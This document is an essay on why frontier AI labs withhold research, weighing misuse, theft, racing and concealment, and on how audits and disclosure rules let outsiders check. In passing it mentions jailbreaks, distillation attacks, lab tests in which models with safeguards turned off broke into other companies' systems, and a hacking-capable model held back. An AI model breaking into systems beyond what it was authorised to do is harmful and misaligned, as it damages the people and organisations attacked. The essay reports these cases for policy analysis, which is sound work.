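# Secrecy in AI labs: when withholding research protects the public, when it hides problems, and how outsiders can check

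## What AI labs keep secret, from whom and why

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish papers and test results, but they also withhold a great deal about how they built their models, what the models did in testing, what went wrong and what they plan to do next. Much of this secrecy is ordinary business practice, and some of it keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. Labs can also withhold information because it would embarrass them.

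Secrecy seems to be growing. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may come from changes in the scoring, since the 2025 edition added new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what their models did once people were using them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least about systems used only inside the company. OpenAI started out promising openness but had turned away from it years earlier.

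### What a lab can withhold

The table below sorts the information into six kinds. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Capability results show what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Safety test results show how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work. An incident is a failure of a model or of the security around it.

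The audience for information matters as much as its content. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers need different facts because they make different decisions. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on corporate disclosure. A benchmark score that helps a researcher may be useless to an investor but quite useful to an attacker.

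| Kind of information | Who might want it | What harm its release could do | Who is blind without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Attackers, foreign states, rivals; auditors and researchers who want to look inside the model | Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot call the copy back | Auditors and researchers; the general public loses little |
| Training methods, including data and computing power | Rivals, foreign states, researchers, people whose work or personal details are in the data | Rivals catch up faster, and so may people who want a dangerous model | Researchers tracing a flaw to its cause; regulators estimating how soon stronger models will come |
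| Capability results | Rivals, attackers, governments, investors, staff, the board | Attackers learn which uses are worth trying; rivals speed up | Governments and a public that need time to prepare |
| Safety test results | Customers, regulators, auditors, the board, attackers | A precise account of a hole in the safeguards helps people get through it | Customers, regulators and directors, who cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one |
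| Incidents | People the incident harmed, regulators, other labs, the press, staff | Details of an unrepaired flaw invite a repeat; lawsuits may follow | Victims, and other labs about to make the same mistake |
| Internal decisions and plans | Staff, the board, investors, regulators, rivals | Rivals learn the strategy; people inside speak less frankly | Staff and directors who might object; regulators asking why the lab judged a model safe |

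Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, but labs do not guard them perfectly. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but does not reliably stop government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays the same report but puts both below level 3.

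A rival can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by collecting the model's outputs in bulk and training another model on them. Because of this method, called distillation, a lab that sells access to a model gives away some information with every answer, however well it protects the weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The warning concerned six firms and four families of models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

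The public learns about safety test results mostly from system cards, the documents in which labs report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Labs long published these by choice. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers were complaining about Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among other things, they asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. The definition matters because a lab that promises to report "at deployment" could delay its report by defining deployment as a later point.

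A California law, *SB 53* (2025), has since removed some of that discretion. Developers with revenues above $500 million a year must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They can include these summaries in a system card.

But that duty begins only when outsiders get the model. The lab uses it in-house before then, and often afterwards too, which is called internal deployment. Many researchers apply the term only to systems that nobody outside the lab can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or making training data, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition is more useful here, because a model on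 sale to the public may have quite different permissions and safeguards when the lab's own engineers run it.

Models used inside a lab may lack the testing and safeguards of its public versions. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have each acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. Someone who had read only about the public versions' safeguards would have misunderstood the conditions of those tests.

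Outsiders may have even less information in the future if labs don't release models that can do AI research themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers on whether labs would release such models. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant said that with internal-only use, "there's just less information." These are opinions from a small sample, so they are not a reliable forecast.

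### The reasons labs give

Preventing misuse is the reason for secrecy with the most obvious public benefit. A lab withholds a result because somebody could use it to build a weapon or attack a computer system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the general term for this worry, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to create the risk, even without detailed instructions. For example, once a nuclear bomb had been shown to be possible, other countries knew that the effort to build one could succeed. Similarly, when a lab announces a new capability, rivals and attackers learn that it can be achieved, even if the lab publishes no method.

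Theft is a separate worry from misuse, though the two often occur together. To prevent it, a lab withholds facts that would help someone steal weights or get past its defences, such as who has access, what the monitoring software looks for, and which attacks worked in testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that an account of how a lab trains a model to behave well will generally not expose a specific weakness, while a description of a particular monitor or filter might. Security concerns therefore apply to much less of a lab's safety work than a broad use of the word "security" suggests.

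Disclosure may also add to racing, the pressure on each lab to move faster because the others are. If a company reveals that it has shifted a large share of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors may feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a real risk of public disclosure and suggest that labs give such figures to a regulator or another third party instead. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also suits whichever lab is ahead, because secrecy helps protect its lead.

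A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as a lab's training methods. Nobody seriously disputes that companies may keep some trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect them, but notes that these limits make independent study harder.

A lab may withhold information because of legal exposure in two different situations. Sometimes publication would itself break the law or a contract, for example by revealing a user's personal details. At other times publication would be lawful but would give evidence to a plaintiff or a regulator. The lab's lawyers may describe both in the same words, even though withholding a user's medical questions protects the user and withholding evidence of the lab's own negligence protects the lab.

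Labs could also fairly argue that keeping internal debates private protects frank discussion. Bostrom cites a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Safety staff may likewise stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to appear in the newspaper.

These reasons don't determine how much a lab should withhold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers privacy, security, trade secrets and other objections to disclosure, but concludes that the industry could improve either transparency or the protection of competing interests without immediately sacrificing the other. Companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, and they can describe a risk in general terms without undermining security, especially when other models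 have already shown the same risk.

### The reasons they seldom give

A lab may keep information secret to protect its image or to avoid scrutiny, so that nobody is in a position to ask questions, demand changes or say no. These motives overlap, but a lab can have one without the other. If a poor test score would change no decision, a lab would have only its image to protect by hiding it. Disclosing how much new code a human reviews before it goes into a training run might embarrass nobody, but could still give a regulator a reason to contact the lab.

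Companies do not put these motives in their policies, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Charnock and colleagues expect labs to be reluctant to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, or to admit that models work with little human oversight. They also suggest that a lab under pressure to publish what it finds may stop looking very hard, which is an argument against careless disclosure rules.

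A lab is engaged in concealment when it withholds information so that others cannot find or judge a problem. Calling the information a hazard does not by itself show whether withholding it is concealment or protects the public. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes an "embarrassment hazard", the risk of distress or reputational damage from the disclosure of embarrassing facts, and he applies it to firms. He also notes that a fugitive faces an information hazard if the police learn where he is. So when a company calls a document an information hazard, the natural question is whom its disclosure could harm.

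AI labs often keep research secret from several parties at once. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting, and that the changes made it harder to publish both commercially valuable techniques and work that could expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Withholding a valuable technique protects a trade secret, while withholding a product weakness might protect users until engineers fix it, protect sales, or both. The delay looks the same to the researcher in every case.

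OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, lets the company redact (remove passages from) or summarise published results "to protect intellectual property or safety", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Readers cannot tell which reason explains a given gap. California's SB 53 lets developers redact required documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but not to protect their reputation. But developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

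### Hidden from the public, or from everyone who could check

A lab can withhold information from the public while still sharing it with people able to check it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Officials can read these reports and summaries, but the public cannot obtain them because California exempts both from its public records law.

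The arrangement leaves gaps because the law defines a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody was hurt, a lab could lose its most valuable model and have no duty to report the theft as a critical incident.

Labs can also keep secrets from their own employees. OpenAI lets employees see only the projects they are cleared for, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. During work on the model o1, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The risk of espionage is a good reason for such rules, which OpenAI describes as part of a broader investment in security. But they also mean that fewer employees can notice when something is wrong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offsets this a little by letting employees ask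 for a summary of test results, with limits for highly sensitive information.

An external audit is a check of a lab's safety claims and practices by a third party, outside both the company and the state, with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot earn a lab justified trust, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It argues just as firmly that outsiders should not accept companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Financial auditors already read confidential books and publish their conclusions. If AI auditors can do the same, a lab that keeps information from the public has to explain separately why it also keeps it from auditors. For example, the danger that terrorists might read a test report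 is a reason to keep it off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a vetted auditor in a locked room.

An employee or executive with a sensitive result needs help deciding whether to withhold it. When a lab refuses to disclose something, regulators, journalists, directors and ordinary readers need help judging whether the secrecy is what the lab says it is.

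## Estimating whether publishing a result would do more harm than good

Suppose a lab finds a way around the safeguards that most chatbots use. Publishing the method would help attackers, but it would also help the people who could repair the safeguards. To weigh the two effects, the lab has to estimate how much harm and protection publishing would add compared with keeping quiet, because attackers may well learn the method anyway.

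### What attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for comparing the harm and good that publishing a result would do. How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and then on whether they could use it. Some results contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a system for detecting fake text also shows how to evade it.

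The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the result but not skilled enough to have found it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A large intelligence agency may be above the zone and a bored teenager below it. Who falls in the zone also depends on what the lab releases. A scientific idea mainly helps people who nearly had it already, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A lab can publish the idea and withhold the code, so it should estimate the effect of releasing each separately.

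Under the framework, the benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to get the fix to everyone who needs it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but it is worth little when a technology has one obvious misuse that everybody has thought of.

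Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is useful for setting policy, but less useful for predicting the effect of one paper. If a rival will publish the same result next month, withholding it delays its release by only a month. But the rival may be using the same argument to justify publishing, so a lab should rely on it only when it has specific evidence that somebody else is about to publish.

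The framework covers little besides deliberate misuse. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what labs are doing, and Shevlane and Dafoe say it should be only one input to a decision. A result could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing, for example because it would also cure a disease.

### An example in months of exposure

This example uses invented numbers and measures harm as the number of months, over a two-year period, in which attackers can use a flaw.

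| | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A fix takes 2 months | 2 months | 50% × 8 months = 4 months |
| No fix exists | 24 months | 50% × 12 months = 6 months |

In the first row, attackers can use the published flaw for two months, until the fix arrives. If the lab keeps quiet, there is a 50% chance that attackers discover the flaw in secret and use it for eight months before defenders notice and repair it. The expected exposure from keeping quiet is four months, compared with two from publishing, so publishing is better.

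In the second row nobody can repair the flaw, so publishing exposes people for the full 24 months. If the lab withholds the result, there is again a 50% chance that attackers secretly discover the flaw. If they do, they find it halfway through the period on average, which leaves them 12 months to use it. The expected exposure from withholding is therefore six months, so withholding is clearly better.

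It helps to check how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the answer. For the fixable flaw, publishing and withholding come out equal if the chance of secret discovery is 25% rather than 50%, or if the fix takes four months rather than two. For the flaw with no fix, withholding is better whatever the chance of discovery. Even if attackers were certain to find the flaw halfway through, they would have 12 months to exploit it, compared with 24 if it were published.

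The example's weakest assumption is probably that every month of exposure is equally bad. After publication anyone can use the flaw, while a secret discovery may stay with one group. If a month of public exposure does more than twice the harm of a month of secret use, withholding is also the better choice in the first row. But secret use can be worse, because nobody is looking for it. A lab can often do less harm than in either column by first telling only the people who can repair the flaw.

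Software security offers some evidence about realistic numbers, which have changed quickly. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), written for Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reports that language models have raised the risk of several parties, including malicious ones, finding the same bug. In an email quoted in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026), Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat says that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period when its finder and the software's maker keep it secret. If the chance of secret discovery in the example rises from 50% to 80%, the loss from withholding the fixable flaw rises from four months to 6.4.

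The time needed for a fix is also easy to underestimate, because people stay exposed until they install the patch. Its release may even make things worse for those who are slow to install it, since attackers can now study a patch and work out the flaw so fast that Silvanovich suggests assuming they need no time at all. If a company took one month to write a patch and its customers took three more to install it, the two months in the table would become four, and publishing would lose its advantage.

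Announcing a flaw while leaving out the details protects people less than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays one programmer's account of using AI agents to find an exploit after hearing little more than a rumour of roughly what the problem was about. The programmer could have used the exploit well before the public patch.

Some organisations have already shortened their disclosure deadlines. Project Zero has replaced its 2021 policy, which gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and 30 more for users to install the patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

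The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited only 14 of them. That rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for all flaws, according to CyberScoop (2026). But VulnCheck also found that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80, according to *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026). About 23% of the attacks began on or before the day of disclosure.

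The low rate suggests that the 50% in the example is far too high for an ordinary flaw. That figure would suit a flaw that attackers badly want, in widely used software. The low rate does not prove that publishing flaws is safe, since defenders may have patched many of them in time and nobody can count attacks that went unnoticed.

### Whether the habits of software security suit AI

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker some time to respond. When AI researchers argued in 2019 about whether OpenAI should release its text generator GPT-2, many borrowed the reasoning behind this practice, saying that attackers could build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept the reasoning for software. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers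 install it automatically. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers are more likely to know about them already.

In some other fields, publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge greatly helps a country that wants a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

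Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary human behaviour rather than a mistake in code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection may not help much either, because somebody would have to monitor telephone calls, put up with false alarms and pay for it all. Attackers can also train their systems to escape detection. The researchers who built Grover, a model for generating fake news, found that the articles which got past their detector were then harder to detect.

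The estimate also depends on who would make the discovery without the publication. Defenders such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and might well find it on their own, while most criminals could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

The argument is sound where nobody can issue a fix, but flaws in AI are not always harder to fix than flaws in software. If a model runs only on the lab's own computers, the lab can respond to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) by changing the safeguards for every customer at once, which is easier than patching most software. If the lab has released the weights, thousands of people may have copies that it cannot update, so the same jailbreak has no complete fix. Voice imitation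 falls between these cases. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but families will keep trusting their relatives' voices.

A lab should therefore estimate the effect of publishing each result rather than rely on a general rule about AI. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that the effect varies between results, and they support their general claim with examples rather than a count of cases.

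Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit software flaws. Faster discovery strengthens the case for disclosing fixable flaws, because secrecy keeps them from attackers for less time. The case for withholding AI research could weaken in a similar way. It rests partly on attackers being unable to make the discovery themselves, which will become less true if they can get a model to do the research.

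### When several labs have the same result

Careful estimates can still be wrong, and the chance that at least one lab makes a mistake grows with the number of labs that could publish the same result. Suppose five well-meaning labs have each found the same result, which would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%.

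When several labs hold a result that would do more harm than good if published, it takes only one lab misjudging the harm for the result to come out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N labs independently has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten labs and p = 0.2, the chance is 89%.

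Bostrom and colleagues give a case from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. The case shows that one dissenter is enough to make information public when everyone else has withheld it, though Bostrom and colleagues do not say that publishing was a mistake.

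The 67% figure assumes that the labs make their mistakes independently. But labs hire from the same small group of people, who read the same papers, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be 20%. The true figure is probably between the two.

One remedy is for labs to compare their reasoning before anyone publishes, although sometimes they can't do this without spreading the dangerous information. Another is for each lab to require a larger apparent net benefit when others could publish too. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, two labs should each publish only if the benefit appears to exceed the harm by about half the typical size of their errors, and four labs should each require twice that margin.

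A majority vote works even better. In the example of five labs, the chance that three or more wrongly judge the result safe is about 6%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the unilateralist's curse assumes labs act on their first impressions. A more thoughtful lab would notice that its decision only matters if every other lab has stayed silent, and that their silence is a reason to think it has missed something. The reply calculates that if there were 15 such labs, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly, a lab that thought publication was good would go ahead only about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper would then be about 43%, compared with 99% if all 15 followed their first impressions. A majority vote would lower it to about 2%, so even thoughtful labs do better if they talk to each other.

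Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is reversed when any one person can block an action. In a lab, this can lead to too much secrecy. If five people can each veto a paper, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, the lab will suppress about 67% of its good papers. A company that needs approval from its security, legal, policy, communications and product teams before publishing should expect to withhold more than it ought to.

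Bostrom and colleagues also discuss an objection based on whistleblowing. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have favoured the leak.

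An AI lab can reasonably consult other labs about a result that criminals might use. But if the result is evidence of the lab's own failures, other labs may share its interest in keeping quiet, so their agreement to withhold it shows very little. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which takes a more favorable view of acting alone, observes that people tend to bring up the unilateralist's curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

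### Helping rivals catch up

Publishing a result that no criminal could use may still do harm by intensifying the race between labs. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if labs shared their algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the front. The leader would then find it harder to stop and fix a problem. If a safety measure took six months to build and test, a lab with a year's lead could add it and stay ahead, but a lab with one month's lead would have to give up first place, perhaps to a less careful competitor. The same is true of safety measures that make a model slower or less capable.

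Bostrom thinks labs should share safety techniques, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about their goals and how they govern themselves. One reason is that outside criticism is especially useful for safety, because a team can deceive itself about safety more easily than about capability, where it gets clearer feedback. He is more doubtful about sharing algorithms and code. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also encourage rivals to hurry.

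Keeping a method secret protects very little if AI is still many years from becoming dangerous, because the method would spread by then anyway. This reason to publish weakens as the dangerous stage gets closer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

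The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, a quantity called enmity (e) in the model. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | Milder rivals, cutting corners matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
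|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Labs now know much more about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the other two rows. Among bitter rivals, learning about each other's progress raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. Among milder rivals who can gain a lot by cutting corners, it lowers the chance from 78% to 67%.

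The results differ because of how teams choose their level of safety. When everybody's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, and it takes larger risks when its lead is smaller. When capabilities are private, weak teams take the largest risks, but they seldom win if capabilities vary widely. If capabilities vary little, all teams fear losing and none is careful. Publishing everyone's progress then at least lets a team with a comfortable lead be more careful.

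The model covers what labs know about their rivals' capabilities. Publishing a method is worse than revealing capabilities because it shrinks the leader's lead. With public capabilities and e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If it publishes a method that cuts its lead to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

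None of these percentages is a forecast. More importantly, only the competing teams in the model respond to information. The model leaves out regulators who could step in, outside researchers who could find mistakes, and members of the public who could object, and most of the case for openness depends on these people.

### The case for near-total openness

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, used to worry that openness would make the AI race worse. He explains why he changed his mind in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. A few dozen people would have to decide whether the system was safe, and an even smaller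 group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to believe. If the system was safe, that smaller group would hold unprecedented power.

He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a lab announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about American AGI through spying, even if the American public doesn't know about it. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

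Kokotajlo would have AI companies keep model weights secret but tell the public what their strongest internal models can do and why they believe those models are safe. He suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally, and letting employees criticise the company's safety arguments in public without permission. He admits that this would help some bad actors learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident in his view.

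His point about spying is stronger for governments than for companies. A foreign intelligence service may know what a lab is doing when a smaller American competitor does not. Publishing could still help that competitor, especially if the lab included its methods.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would become public immediately, which the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls total research transparency. Anyone could buy computing time in the same data centres as the labs and run experiments on the latest models. The weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information would stay locked inside the data centres, where even the labs' own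 researchers couldn't view them directly.

The plan compares this with two more secretive arrangements. In one, auditors work inside the data centres and governments release edited versions of their reports. In the other, researchers and auditors must stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of new algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% with edited reports and 14% if nobody could leave. It calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the estimates are roughly right, publishing edited reports would sacrifice much public scrutiny while still allowing almost half of new algorithmic progress to leak.

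According to the AI Futures Project's plan, the decision to publish depends mainly on whether secret AI projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. The group is more worried about bad regulation, because if research stayed secret, officials would have to rely on experts employed by the companies they were regulating.

The plan also expects transparency to weaken the race, while Bostrom feared nearly the opposite. Companies compete to find better algorithms because they can keep them to themselves. If every discovery went straight to their competitors, they would have less reason to look for new algorithms, particularly ones that made their models harder to monitor. The plan acknowledges that labs might also avoid safety research that could make them look bad, since they could no longer hide the results.

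Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, judges the proposal from her experience of trying to get information out of labs. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had just helped run a study of risks at several companies. METR had to write its questions in advance and show that each was plainly connected to the risk of AI escaping human control. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had received. When more people could join the discussion, they raised many points the group had not considered.

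With total transparency, outsiders would not need to know in advance which facts would turn out to matter. But Cotra calls it "a very tall order", because the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely. METR works on building such a system, so she has an interest in it, but she acknowledges that it would be a poorer basis for trust than full transparency.

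### Which assumptions decide between secrecy and openness

Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals could go faster than they already do. If they have spare staff and computers, news of a breakthrough may persuade them to put these to work, as Bostrom feared. If they are already racing as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo believes, the news changes little. But a better algorithm can still help a company that is already at full speed, so Kokotajlo's argument supports announcing what a model can do more than explaining how to build it.

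The argument for protecting a leading lab's advantage also depends on the lab using that advantage to be careful. A lab that keeps its methods secret to gain six months for safety work has a good reason, provided it spends the time that way. If it uses its lead to build the next model sooner, secrecy has removed outside scrutiny without making anyone safer.

The benefit of openness depends on whether outsiders can act on what they learn. Under the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan, governments could see a dangerous experiment and ban it, and every company would have to share its methods. If one lab published its algorithms today, it would give them to competitors who had promised nothing in return. The plan therefore supports an international agreement but gives little reason for a lab to publish its training methods without one. Telling the public what a model can do, or that it failed a safety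 test, depends less on a treaty because journalists, customers and existing regulators can already respond.

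## Choosing what to withhold, from whom and for how long

When the estimate supports withholding a result, a lab still has to choose how much to hold back. It can publish the finding without the method, tell ten people instead of everyone, or publish everything three months later. If it restricts the result more than the danger requires, it loses help that outside researchers and defenders could have given.

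### The options between publishing and silence

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: publish everything, but later | People who need time to prepare or to install a patch | Nobody outside can repeat the work or build defences on it until the date comes | Nobody uses the time, or the lab keeps moving the date. The sign is a second postponement with no new reason |
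| Findings without methods | The recipe, while the public still gets a warning | Outsiders cannot replicate the result and have to trust the lab | Skilled readers work out the method. Independent versions appear soon after the announcement |
| Private warning to those who can fix the problem | Users, until the fix arrives | Defenders the lab did not think of stay exposed, and few people can check the fix | The company ignores the report, or somebody leaks it. The deadline passes without a patch, or attacks begin before it |
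| Staged release: publish a model in steps, with time between steps to watch for harm | The public, from harms that an early version would reveal | Researchers work on a weaker model than the one that matters | Harm takes longer to appear than the gap between steps. Each step goes ahead on schedule whatever the lab has seen |
| Structured access: let chosen people use or study a model without handing over its weights | The weights, and the lab's ability to cut off a user | Researchers outside the group cannot replicate anything, and the lab can leave out its critics | An approved user lets others in. The lab sees unfamiliar activity, or a journalist calls |
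| Sharing with governments only | Knowledge that companies and the public could do little with, such as a route to a weapon | Researchers who might have built a defence never hear of the problem | Officials lack the skill or power to act, or keep a flaw for their own spying. Months later nobody can name anything the report changed |
| Need-to-know rules inside the lab | Anything that a careless or bribed employee could give away | Fewer colleagues can spot a mistake | People who would have objected learn of the project after its launch, or a contractor turns out to have access that nobody recorded |

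Delaying publication does good only if someone uses the time. Researchers can withhold news of a software flaw until it is patched, but there is usually nothing to wait for with a paper on a training method, so delaying it mainly gives the lab a head start on its rivals. Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, is similarly useful only if the lab has decided beforehand what it is watching for and what would make it stop.

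Readers cannot test findings published without methods. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and over 99% of them had no patch yet. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe some of these flaws without naming the software, and they admit that this makes some of their claims hard to verify.

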